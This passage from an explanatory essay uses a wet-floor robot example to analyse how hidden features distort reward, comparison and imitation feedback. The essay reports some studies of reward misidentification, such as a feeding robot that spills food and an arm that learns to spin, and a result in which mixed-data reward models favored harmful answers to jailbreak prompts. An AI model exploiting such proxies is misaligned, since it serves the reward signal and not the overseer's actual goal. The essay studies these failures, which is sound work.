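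| Failure to take a safe compromise | The robot goes fast on a floor that may be wet | Replace a large loss with a smaller one |
| Wrong guess where no compromise exists | The robot has to pass a pillar on one side or the other, and one side is wet | Teach the better guess, at most |

If a warning light reveals the hidden feature to the robot, speeding past the light is an ordinary mistake. The overseer's better view of the floor doesn't affect whether training can correct it.

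Training can also reduce failures of memory. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents that had to reach a given point in a building and could sense only their own movement. They had recurrent networks but no built-in ability to make maps. Reinforcement learning alone taught them to follow walls, detect collisions and take shortcuts. They succeeded about 95 percent of the time in new environments and drew on about 1,000 steps of past experience. Most of an untrained agent's failures were decision errors, although an observer who watched it bump into walls might have blamed its lack of sight.

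When feedback teaches a compromise, it improves the average but makes some cases worse. When the robot learns to go slowly, it gains 36 points on every wet floor and loses 4 on every dry one. No policy can slow the robot on wet floors and also keep its speed on dry ones, even if the overseer wants both.

Because of the pillar, the robot must pass on the left or the right. Suppose the dry side gives a reward of 10, the wet side gives −30, and each side is equally likely to be wet. The robot averages −10 whichever side it takes. If it slips on the left and feedback teaches it to go right, it will succeed whenever the water is on the left and slip whenever the water is on the right. The feedback fixes one case but breaks its alias, the case that looks the same to the robot but needs the opposite action. A robot with full sight would get 10 every time, so the information gap is 20 and the decision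 error is zero, even though the robot slips on half its crossings.

Feedback can still help if the odds are uneven. If the left side is wet only 30 percent of the time, going left earns an average reward of −2 and going right earns −18, so training can teach the robot to go left. Any further improvement requires changing what the robot can see or do. For example, adding a slow speed that earned a reward of 6 on either side would let the robot compromise instead of guessing, and would help more than any amount of further training.

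### Learning to look

The information gap depends on the available actions as well as the sensors, because some actions produce new observations. Suppose the robot can test the floor before crossing, which subtracts 1 from its total. It then goes fast on dry floors for a total of 9 and slowly on wet ones for a total of 5, which averages 8.2. The best value attainable from its history has risen from 6 to 8.2, so the information gap has shrunk from 3.2 to 1. A robot that always goes slowly without testing still earns 6, but 2.2 points of its regret are now decision error, which feedback can remove by teaching it to test the floor.

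A perfect check is worthwhile at any cost below 3.2, the value of perfect information, and less reliable checks are worth less. A check that is right 90 percent of the time, on wet and dry floors alike, would raise the average to 8.16 before subtracting its cost. At 70 percent, the average would be only 6.08, so the robot should not pay 1 for the check. Similarly, in the maintenance example of Andriotis and colleagues, the best plan stopped paying for inspections when they identified a part's condition correctly less than about 60 percent of the time.

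Sometimes it is best to observe repeatedly. In an example from Cassandra and colleagues, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger, which incurs a small penalty and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. The best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the tiger is less dangerous, it is best to listen only once, or not at all.

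Robots have begun to learn such behaviour from rewards. Hu and colleagues trained robot arms to search for objects that were out of view, in some tasks using only a camera on the wrist. Extra sensors helped evaluate the robot's actions during training, but the trained policy could not use them. Across eight simulated and real tasks, the method outperformed both imitation of demonstrations and the same training without the extra sensors. They rewarded success at the task because a reward based only on uncertainty might encourage the robot to look at the unseen back of a shelf as much as at the place where a toy is likely to be. Similarly, in the wet floor example, an observation has value only if it might change the robot's speed.

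Training can discourage an agent from looking if it evaluates each action as though the agent could see everything. Cassandra and colleagues describe a simple planning method that assumes the agent's uncertainty will disappear after its next action. Suppose the robot can also pause without penalty. The method would value a pause at 9.2 and a check at 8.2, because it assumes the robot will know the state of the floor after either action. The robot would therefore keep pausing forever without learning anything.

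An overseer can introduce a similar bias if it sees that the floor is dry and marks the check down as a waste of a point. For the robot to learn to check, the feedback must give the check credit for the better choice of speed that follows. Scores for whole crossings do this automatically, since crossings that begin with a check average 8.2.

### Learning to represent what the sensors deliver

A critic might object that training often teaches an agent to perceive things it previously missed. For example, penalizing the robot for crossing water quickly might teach its network to register the faint sheen it had ignored, with no change to the camera.

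There is good evidence that networks can learn this way. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions in several partially observable tasks, including mazes in which the agent had to remember an earlier cue. They measured how much information the networks' internal states contained about the correct belief state. During training, the internal states came to contain more information about variables that mattered to the choice of action and less about variables that didn't. Networks with more information about the correct belief state also tended to earn higher returns.

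Similar representations can form without rewards. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) examined a network trained to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals. The training data did not label the subgoals, but simple classifiers could identify the current one from the network's internal activity, with accuracy rising from 30 percent in early layers to about 50 percent around the middle. The network had inferred the subgoals, imperfectly, from observed behaviour.

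These results are compatible with the premise that a policy depends only on the history, because the history includes everything the sensors recorded. The sheen was in the robot's history from the start, so the 3.2 points it lost by ignoring the sheen were decision error. Calculating the information gap from what the network currently represents would make the gap look larger than it is, and might lead an overseer to give up on an error that further training could fix.

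### Avoiding ambiguous situations

An agent may also be able to avoid situations it cannot tell apart. Suppose the robot can take a carpeted detour that gives a reward of 7 whether or not the main floor is wet. It then doesn't need to observe whether the floor is wet, and feedback can teach it to take the detour every time. This seems to conflict with the idea that feedback can do nothing about the information gap.

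However, V_hist is the best value over all policies, including those that avoid the main floor, so it is 7 when the detour is available. The detour also raises the average value of full sight to 9.4, since a robot that could see the water would go fast on dry floors and take the detour otherwise. The information gap is therefore 2.4. Training can't remove this gap, but it can remove the decision error of 1 for a robot that always crosses the main floor slowly.

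This shows that the gap must be calculated for the whole task, because an overseer who considered only crossings of the main floor would miss the benefit of going elsewhere. The decodability error that Song and colleagues describe likewise depends on the agent's policy, because some policies lead to clearer situations than others.

### Feedback as an observation

So far, the overseer's score has arrived too late to help on the same floor. If the floor stays the same for several crossings, the robot can learn about the floor from its first score. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that agents usually ignore rewards when updating their beliefs, even though rewards can help identify the hidden state.

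Suppose the floor stays either wet or dry for ten crossings in a row, with the same odds as before. The robot could go fast on the first crossing, then keep going fast if it scores 10 or slow down if it scores −30.

| Policy over ten crossings | Dry floor (0.8) | Wet floor (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One fast trial, then adapt | 100 | 24 | 84.8 |
| Full sight | 100 | 60 | 92 |

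If the robot can't see its scores, the best it can do is always go slowly, and the information gap is 32. The gap falls to 7.2 if it can see them. This is the average loss from making the first crossing blind, and it stays the same however many crossings follow. Over n crossings, the trial policy averages a total of 9.2n − 7.2 and always going slowly averages 6n, so the trial policy scores higher on average when there are three or more crossings.

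The robot has to risk a fast crossing to identify the floor, because a slow one earns 6 on either floor. Hirling and colleagues analyse a similar choice between a fair coin, whose outcomes carry no information, and a biased coin that may be better or worse. More generally, they find that the best policy sometimes chooses the option that currently looks worse because its result will be more informative, and does so more readily when more rounds remain. Their agents need many tosses to identify the better coin, whereas the robot needs only one fast crossing to identify the floor.

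Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to experiment like this if the agent can see and remember its past rewards. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network its previous action and reward as inputs. They kept its memory across several episodes of the same hidden task, cleared it before the next task, and trained the network to maximise its total reward over all the episodes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this objective gives the agent an implicit reason to explore early, because what it learns will improve the later episodes.

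Duan and colleagues tested the method on sets of options that each paid out with an unknown probability. With five options and ten tries, the network won 6.7 times on average, against 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for a strong hand-designed method. With 50 options and 500 tries, it won 438.9 times, against 463.7 for the hand-designed method. When they trained the same type of network to copy the hand-designed method, it performed as well as that method. The network therefore had enough memory, and its shortfall with 50 options was a decision error that reinforcement learning had failed to remove.

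Feedback can also be given in words. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) had one language model attempt a problem and another comment on its errors without revealing the answer. The second model could see the solution or the results of hidden tests. The first model could then try again, and it earned a reward if it succeeded within a fixed number of turns. The comments became part of its history, like a score after the robot's first crossing.

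Klissarov and colleagues found that models that hadn't been trained on conversations with such comments tended to repeat their initial answers. When they trained a small model, Gemma 3 12b, on mathematics problems, training on single attempts improved its first answers about as much as training on conversations did. But only the model trained on conversations gained a larger advantage with each round of comments, and some of that advantage carried over to programming problems. Failing to use feedback that is already in the history is a decision error, and further training can reduce it.

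This way of reducing the information gap works only while the feedback continues. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) consider a human supervisor who provides rewards and then leaves. The agent no longer sees its rewards, but its task is the same. If this happened to the robot, its best option over ten crossings would be to go slowly, for a total of 60. If it took the missing score as a good sign and kept going fast, its total would average only 20.

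Some outcomes may never be visible, even during training. In an example from Kazemipour and colleagues, one path leads to a snake, another to gold, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never observe where the third path leads. Their algorithm tries to observe every reward it can and assumes the worst about the rest, so it chooses the gold. Unlike this agent, the robot on the wet floor can learn from its scores how often going fast goes badly, and it bases its caution on that.

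An agent may also be able to request feedback. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can press a button to turn on a monitor that shows its rewards, but incurs a penalty for doing so. At first it needs the monitor to learn which location gives the most reward. After that, it should go there with the monitor off, since it receives the reward whether or not it sees it. The robot could likewise do without scores after learning that slow crossings are best on average, but it would need a new score each day to find out whether the floor is wet.

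## Why feedback on hidden features reaches the agent as noise

A robot that can't see water has to learn from its scores that going slowly is better. This is easy to miss because most fast crossings earn 10, which is more than any slow crossing earns. Occasionally a fast crossing earns −30, and nothing else in the robot's history distinguishes it from the others. The overseer knows that each score is correct for a particular floor, but the robot sees only different scores for the same action.

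### How much of the variation comes from the hidden feature

The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, divides this variation by its origin. If R is the score, h the history, a the action and z the hidden feature, then

Var(R | h, a) = Var_z(E[R | h, a, z]) + E_z[Var(R | h, a, z)]

The first term, the reward noise, measures how much the average score changes with the hidden feature. The second term is the variation that remains once the hidden feature is fixed, so the overseer can't predict it either.

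Going fast has a mean score of 2 and a reward noise of 0.8 × 8² + 0.2 × 32² = 256, a standard deviation of 16. Going slowly has no reward noise because it earns 6 on either floor. The second term is zero at both speeds because the floor and the speed completely determine the score.

Randomness that neither the overseer nor the agent can observe would add to the second term. Suppose the robot falls on only half of its fast crossings of wet floors, scoring −70 when it falls and 10 when it doesn't. Its average score on those crossings is still −30, so the reward noise is still 256. But the randomness of the falls adds 0.2 × 40² = 320, for a total of 576. An overseer who sees the water knows that a fall is likely, but not whether the robot will fall on a particular crossing.

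Overseers also make mistakes. If they are too generous as often as they are too harsh, the mistakes add to the second term and average out. Mistakes that are mostly in one direction don't average out. An overseer who overlooked the water on three out of every five wet floors, and scored those fast crossings 10, would raise the average for going fast to 6.8. The robot would then learn to go fast, and more such scores would only make it more certain. Reward noise doesn't have this effect, because every score is correct and the average approaches the true value of 2.

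The average approaches 2 slowly. After n fast crossings its standard error is 16/√n, which is the typical distance between the robot's average and the true one. Crossing slowly is better by 4 points, which equals two standard errors only after 64 fast crossings. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives a more cautious rule that holds for scores with any distribution. Var/(δε²) trials are enough to keep the error within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 4 points with 95 percent confidence, that is 320 crossings.

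Small samples are especially misleading here because bad scores are rare. About one robot in nine would meet no wet floor in its first ten fast crossings, so going fast would seem to always earn 10.

### What more data resolves

After 6,400 fast crossings, the standard error is down to 0.2, so the robot has an almost exact estimate of the average score for going fast. But it can predict the next score no better than before. Each score is still either 10 or −30, with a standard deviation of 16, and more feedback doesn't reduce that noise.

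Statisticians call uncertainty about the average "epistemic" and the remaining unpredictability "aleatoric". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) stresses that the division depends on which features the learner has. In its example, two classes overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object but separate completely when it has a second. Likewise, water is a source of randomness for the robot because its camera can't detect it, but a moisture sensor could.

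*JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more samples to reduce epistemic uncertainty and measuring more features per sample to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. An extra feature reduces aleatoric uncertainty on average, but can increase it in individual cases. A property that seems very unlikely to sell based on its other features may have an even chance once the model also takes into account that it is a Park Avenue penthouse. Similarly, if a crude moisture sensor raised the robot's estimated probability that the floor is wet from 20 to 50 percent, the variance of a fast score on that floor would rise from 256 to 400.

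"More data" can therefore mean more samples from the usual source or samples from a different one. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes this point about a kind of uncertainty that an informed observer would not have. No number of samples from the usual source removes it, but one sample from elsewhere does. Similarly, one reading from a good sensor would settle the robot's uncertainty about the floor in front of it, even if another thousand scores could not.

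### Equal shifts and changes in the best action

Some hidden features change the scores without changing what the agent should do. Suppose the overseer adds to the score the value of the robot's parcel, which is 0 or 40 with equal probability. The robot can't see what it is carrying. Its scores now vary much more, but the parcel adds the same amount at either speed, so knowing its value wouldn't help the robot choose between them.

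Dietterich and colleagues proved a general version of this for tasks that last many steps. In their example, the controller of a mobile phone network loses reward for every customer with a slow connection. The number of customers depends on news, accidents and special events that the controller can't influence. If the reward is the sum of a part the actions can't affect and a part they can, any policy that is best for the second part alone is also best for the whole. But the first part still slows learning, because the agent needs many trials to average it out.

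The table shows how three hidden features would affect the robot. In the first row, the floor is always dry.

| Hidden feature | Fast score minus slow score | Variance of a fast score | Information gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel value of 0 or 40 | Always 4 | 400 | 0 |
| Water, if going fast on it earned 7 | 4 if dry, 1 if wet | 1.44 | 0 |
| Water, with the actual payoffs | 4 if dry, −36 if wet | 256 | 3.2 |

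An information gap appears only when a hidden feature changes which action scores higher. The parcel produces the most noise but no gap, so the amount of noise is a poor guide to the gap. Even with water alone, raising the probability of a wet floor from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the variance of a fast score from 144 to 400 but reduces the information gap from 3.6 to 2.

When a hidden feature changes the value of both actions by the same amount, comparing the actions on the same case cancels its effect. Suppose the water and the parcel both vary. If the robot tries its two speeds on separate crossings, it needs about 264 crossings at each speed before the 4-point difference equals two standard errors. If a simulator can replay each crossing at the other speed, with the same floor and parcel, 64 pairs are enough, because the parcel's value cancels within each pair. Methods that reduce variance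 by subtracting a baseline rely on the same cancellation. The water still adds noise because its effect depends on the speed.

### Averaging scores and averaging comparisons

When feedback is a numerical score, noise from a hidden feature slows learning but doesn't change the average the model learns. Suppose a fast crossing scores 10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, depending on a feature the model can't observe. The model predicts the score with a single number q, and training minimises the average squared error, 0.8(q − 10)² + 0.2(q + 30)². The minimum is at q = 2, the true mean. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for any number of options and any hidden feature.

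Under the Bradley-Terry model, an overseer who compares a fast and a slow crossing of the same floor prefers the fast one 98.2 percent of the time if the floor is dry and almost never if it is wet. Since the floor is dry 80 percent of the time, the fast crossing wins about 78.6 percent of all comparisons (0.8 × 98.2).

In the usual training method, these comparisons are used to train a reward model, a network that learns to assign scores consistent with the overseer's choices. Those scores then serve as the reward for training the agent. If the reward model also gets no information about the water, it has to fit all the comparisons with a single difference d between the scores for fast and slow. The best fit satisfies 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = 0.786, so d = 1.30, while the true average difference is −4. A robot trained on this reward model would learn to go fast, and unlimited comparisons would not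 correct it.

The error arises because a comparison records only which option won. The loss on a wet floor counts as one defeat whether the margin is 36 points or 3,600, so four narrow wins outweigh one huge loss. The table gives results for other probabilities of a wet floor.

| Probability of a wet floor | True average difference | Fast crossing wins | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 93.3% | 2.63 |
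| 0.2 | −4 | 78.6% | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | −12 | 58.9% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | −16 | 49.1% | −0.04 |

Going slowly is better whenever the probability of a wet floor is above 0.1, but the reward fitted to the comparisons is higher for going fast until that probability reaches about 0.49. Between these values, the agent learns to go fast when it should go slowly.

An overseer whose choices were ten times less sensitive to differences in payoff would do better. The fast crossing would then win only 60 percent of the time on dry floors and 2.7 percent on wet ones, or 48.4 percent overall, so the fitted reward would favour going slowly. This overseer would choose a slightly better option only a little more than half the time, but would still almost always reject one that was 36 points worse, so the frequencies would better reflect the sizes of the differences.

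A designer could not tell from the comparisons alone that hidden features affected them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows when a Bradley-Terry model can represent a set of preferences exactly. It always can when there are only two options, so the fitted difference of 1.30 reproduces the 78.6 percent exactly.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

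Siththaranjan and colleagues treat this as one case of a broader problem they call hidden context, meaning any information that affects the feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context can come from variables that the human can observe and the AI can't, differences between the people giving feedback, mixtures of several objectives, and human irrationality.

In the leading example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on university admissions and asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for students from poor families. Most users are well off and would rather read something else, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Income is the hidden feature here, like the water on the floor in the earlier example.

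A reward model trained on comparisons provably ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option, when every pair is equally likely to be compared. The name comes from a voting rule that gives each candidate points for every rival ranked below it.

Under this rule, the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are compared. Suppose the overseer always picks the better crossing, so going fast beats going slowly on 80 percent of floors. Now add four ways of giving up, such as stopping at the door or a metre past it, each worth 0. Going fast beats each of these 80 percent of the time, so its expected wins against all five alternatives total 5 × 0.8 = 4.0. Going slowly beats each of the four every time and beats going fast on 20 percent of floors, for a total of 4.2. The reward model now scores going slowly higher,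 although the payoffs of the two speeds haven't changed.

Extreme payoffs count for so little because an option's Borda count can be written as its average percentile among all the options, with the percentile taken separately for each value of the hidden feature. Going fast on a wet floor already ranks last, so a worse payoff can't lower its percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be an advantage, since a system that gave full weight to extreme preferences might cater to a few people with dangerous ones.

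Comparisons do rank options correctly in some cases. One sufficient condition is that the hidden context adds random variation that is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, with mild restrictions on the distribution's shape. The wet floor example doesn't meet this condition because the standard deviation is 16 for one speed and 0 for the other.

A better algorithm can't solve this problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic method that learns only from comparisons gets the ranking wrong on some task, even with unlimited data. The wet floor example shows why. If going fast on a wet floor earned 5 instead of −30, an overseer who always picked the better crossing would make the same choices. But going fast would then average 9, making it the better policy. The same comparisons fit both tasks, so any ranking learned from them is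 wrong for at least one.

The paper also proposes a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model assigns each option a range of possible scores. The variance of those scores estimates how much hidden context affects the option. To summarise a dataset, the paper uses r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from visible differences between options. For the robot's true payoffs, the variance between the two speeds' averages is 4 and the average variance within a speed is 128, so r² is 4/(4 + 128), or about 0.03.

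A 2023 test of the method used chatbot conversations in which annotators had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward models were not given the standard used for each pair. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined.

Training on the combined data made an ordinary reward model more likely to favor harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving such answers. A model trained on harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 3.7 percent of the time, while one trained on the combined data did so 25.1 percent of the time. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4 percent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary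 model.

Judging by the bottom of the range would also slow the robot down, but it is a different standard from the average payoff. A robot that considered only the worst 1 percent of outcomes would go slowly even if just 5 percent of floors were wet, although going fast would then be better on average. The impossibility result also still applies. The comparisons alone don't determine the shape of the distribution of scores, so the model has to assume one.

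### Recovering the size of a difference

Research since 2025 has measured how much harm these errors can do and looked for extra information that would prevent them. Most of this research concerns users who disagree with each other, but the mathematics is the same if each user stands for one value of the hidden feature.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines distortion as the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β sets how sensitive choices are to differences in utility. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 on some task. Standard training on comparisons does worse, with a worst case of at least about β.

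On this scale, the robot's payoffs correspond to a β of 40, so some tasks would have a distortion of about 20 whatever the method. The wet floor's distortion is only 1.125, because going slowly has a rescaled utility of 0.9 and going fast has 0.8. Gölz and colleagues find that Nash learning, which selects a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. But going fast wins 78.6 percent of its comparisons with going slowly, so Nash learning would choose the wrong speed here too.

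The most direct remedy is to ask annotators how much better one option is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. These judgments took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than simple choices. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained only on choices. The amounts distinguish a dangerous medical error from a spelling mistake, which choices barely do because an annotator would pick the better answer almost every time in both cases.

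Repeating the same comparison can also reveal the size of a difference, provided that the overseer sometimes chooses differently. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) show that the number of repetitions needed per case grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options. However, they hold β fixed, which matters in the wet floor example. The fast crossing of a wet floor would win about once in four quadrillion comparisons, so no realistic number of repetitions would distinguish a 36-point loss from a 20-point one. Repetitions are also scarce in practice. One public dataset they describe has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

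Response times are easier to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when the options differ more in value to them. The overseer would choose the slow crossing when the floor is wet almost nine times as quickly as the fast crossing when it is dry. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together determine the average preference, even if each person makes only one choice. They tested their method on simulated data and on human choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. The error of a method that used only choices stopped shrinking as data accumulated, while theirs performed as well as a method given the threshold in advance. Their main result assumes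 that everyone has the same threshold, and standard datasets for training language models don't record response times yet.

### Memorising individual cases

With limited data, a learner may also appear to overcome the noise by memorising it. No two photographs of a floor are identical, and a large network can use details such as a scuff mark or a shadow to recall which training floors gave −30. The robot could then average 9.2 on those floors, as if it saw the water. But these details don't help it predict whether a new floor is wet. If it went fast on 80 percent of new floors, regardless of whether they were wet, it would average 2.8, which is worse than going slowly every time.

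Variety in the training cases makes memorising harder. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early test in which researchers multiplied some of the rewards by random numbers between −1 and 1. Agents trained on a single random version of the task learned the meaningless rewards, but agents trained on 100 versions couldn't memorise them all and learned the true reward instead, unless the researchers had randomised all the rewards.

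A more recent example comes from penetration testing, in which an agent searches a computer network for weaknesses. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), an agent trained on four fixed networks scored 195 on average on those networks but failed badly on 100 new ones. The same sequences of observations recurred so often in training that it could memorize the right moves for each. An agent trained on constantly changing networks scored 167 on both its training networks and new ones. It scored lower in training but did better on new networks because it had to learn how to gather information about a network it didn't know.

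*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) treats limited training data as a source of hidden state. Several environments may fit everything the agent saw in training, and after deployment the agent doesn't know which of them it is in. The task may therefore be partially observable even if the agent's sensors show the complete current state.

### Relying on a visible proxy

A learner may instead find a visible feature that happens to accompany the hidden one. Suppose cleaners wash the floor every morning, so the floor is wet exactly when low sunlight comes through the windows. A robot that goes slowly in low sunlight averages 9.2, an improvement, because the light predicts the water. Then the cleaners move to the evening. The robot now goes slowly on dry morning floors and fast on wet evening ones, and averages 1.2, which is worse than if it had ignored the light.

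Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. They trained a reward model on synthetic comparisons based on the task's true reward, which took account of whether the food reached the person's mouth. The resulting policy succeeded 97.3 percent of the time when the reward model could observe everything relevant to the reward, and 4.0 percent of the time when it couldn't observe the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The reward model had put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, and also rewarded a joint angle and arm movements that had nothing to do with feeding.

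The robot's inability to see the food can't explain this failure, because a robot trained directly on the true numerical reward couldn't see it either and succeeded 99.0 percent of the time. That robot's scores fell whenever food spilled, so it could learn to carry the spoon steadily. The reward model couldn't tell a full spoon from an empty one, so its scores didn't reflect spills.

Training an agent on a learned reward can itself change circumstances in a way that makes the proxy fail. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the reward model's inputs included everything it needed. The model picked the better of two unseen attempts 96.6 percent of the time. But speed was weakly correlated with reward in its training data, and the arm learned to spin as fast as it could. The comparisons included almost no such spinning, so the accuracy test had not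 covered it. Random errors in the comparisons made these failures worse, often without lowering the test accuracy.

Larger models also use proxies. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They trained and tested some of the models without the images, so many of their judgments should have been guesswork. On three datasets, these models chose the preferred answer 85.4, 99.5 and 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.1, 100 and 87.0 percent for models with the images. In one dataset, the creators had made the bad answers by inserting false details into good ones, which left traces in the wording.

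Models that had the images relied on such traces too. When Li and colleagues tested these models on a different dataset from the one used in training, average accuracy fell from 91.4 to 68.1 percent. Giving more weight in training to the examples that a text-only model got wrong raised it to 78.5 percent. This method pushes the model to use an image already in its input, so it could not have helped the feeding robot's reward model, which had no observation of the food.

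## Demonstrations and advice from someone who sees more

An overseer who demonstrates the task will move quickly on the 80 percent of floors that are dry and slowly on the rest. The robot can't tell these floors apart, so the demonstrations pair the same observation with two different actions. The robot's reward depends on how it interprets these demonstrations.

| How the robot learns | What it does | Average reward |
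|---|---|---|
| Matches the teacher's frequencies | Fast 80 percent of the time, at random | 2.8 |
| Copies the teacher's most common choice | Always fast | 2 |
| Learns from reward | Always slow | 6 |

Either way of copying earns less than going slowly every time, even though each demonstration showed the best speed for its floor.

Each demonstration is in effect a hindsight label. It shows the best action given the hidden feature, regardless of what the learner could have known. "Fast" is the right label for a floor known to be dry, but the robot has to choose a speed when the floor is wet with probability 0.2. To do that, it needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Like comparisons, the labels don't include this information, so the most common label is wrong whenever the probability of a wet floor is between 0.1 and 0.5.

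More demonstrations only give the robot a more exact estimate of the 80 percent. It also doesn't help to let the robot drive and then ask the overseer which speed would have been best. DAgger, a standard method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects labels this way, but on single crossings 80 percent of the labels would still be "fast".

### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that this kind of averaging is what imitation normally produces. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to the teacher's action. If the robot goes fast with probability q, its average loss is −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.8. In general, the learner's policy π_IL at an observation o is

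π_IL(o) = E[π_teach(s) | o]

where π_teach(s) gives the teacher's action probabilities in situation s, and the average is over the situations that produce o, weighted by how often they occur in training. The result assumes that the learner can represent any policy based on its observations and that training finds the minimum.

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. Often a more useful measure is the reward a learner loses by copying a teacher whose choices depend on features the learner cannot see. On the wet floor, the teacher averages 9.2 and the frequency-matching robot averages 2.8, a shortfall of 6.4. Half of this shortfall is the information gap, and the other half is decision error that the robot acquired by copying.

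In their main example, poisoned doors, an agent faces N doors. The first is locked with a fixed code, and opening it earns 1. The others are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, earns 2, and the rest earn −2. A teacher who knows where the 2 is always opens that door. The teacher seems to pick an unlocked door at random to a learner who doesn't know where the 2 is. A learner that copies this averages −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which is −0.67 with four doors and approaches −2 as the number of doors grows. The learner's best policy is to enter the code and earn 1 every time.

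The teacher never chooses the locked door, so the demonstrations contain no example of what the learner should do. The wet-floor demonstrations at least show the teacher going slowly sometimes, but they would never show the robot testing the floor before crossing it, because a teacher who can see the water has no reason to test.

Weihs and colleagues ran the task with four doors and a ten-digit code. Each digit had three possible values, which makes 59,049 codes. Imitation scored −0.59, close to the predicted −0.67. Reinforcement learning scored 0, the same as an agent that learned to avoid the poisoned doors but never found the code. Standard combinations of the two also scored below zero. Starting with imitation can make matters worse, because the agent must first unlearn its habit of opening unlocked doors and then still find the code by luck.

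Copying can also make a learner wander at random when a simple search would work. In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and only the teacher knows which end. The teacher walks straight to the goal, so half the demonstrations go left and half go right. A learner that copies them steps left or right at random until it can see an end. If the ends are 20 cells away and the learner can see one cell ahead, it takes 361 steps on average to see an end, compared with 19 if it keeps walking in one direction. In experiments with a two-dimensional version, learners did nearly as well as possible when the teacher's range of vision matched their own, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further.

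### Copying only some of the teacher's choices

A learner can rely on demonstrations more in some situations than in others. ADVISOR, a method proposed by Weihs and colleagues, trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation and checks how well it reproduces the teacher's action in each situation. The main policy mostly imitates where the auxiliary policy does well and mostly learns from reward where it does badly. In poisoned doors, where ADVISOR scored the maximum of 1, this lets the learner copy the digits of the code, which never change, while learning from reward which door to choose.

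The weight on imitation is e^(−αd), where d measures how far the auxiliary policy's action probabilities are from the teacher's and α is a setting. In the wet-floor example, the auxiliary policy goes fast 80 percent of the time, so it is closer to the teacher on dry floors than on wet ones. With α = 1, the weight would be 0.8 on dry floors and 0.2 on wet ones, so imitation would pull the robot toward going fast even more strongly than before. Weihs and colleagues acknowledge that situations the learner can't tell apart may get different weights, and suggest averaging the distance over such situations.

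Amiri, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *PriPG-RL*, use the value of the teacher's action rather than its predictability. They trained a four-legged robot to walk to a goal past six obstacles that it couldn't sense. A planning program that knew where the obstacles were controlled the robot at first. After that, the robot chose its own actions, but training kept pulling it toward the planner's choices with a weight of

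1/(1 + e^(−A/τ))

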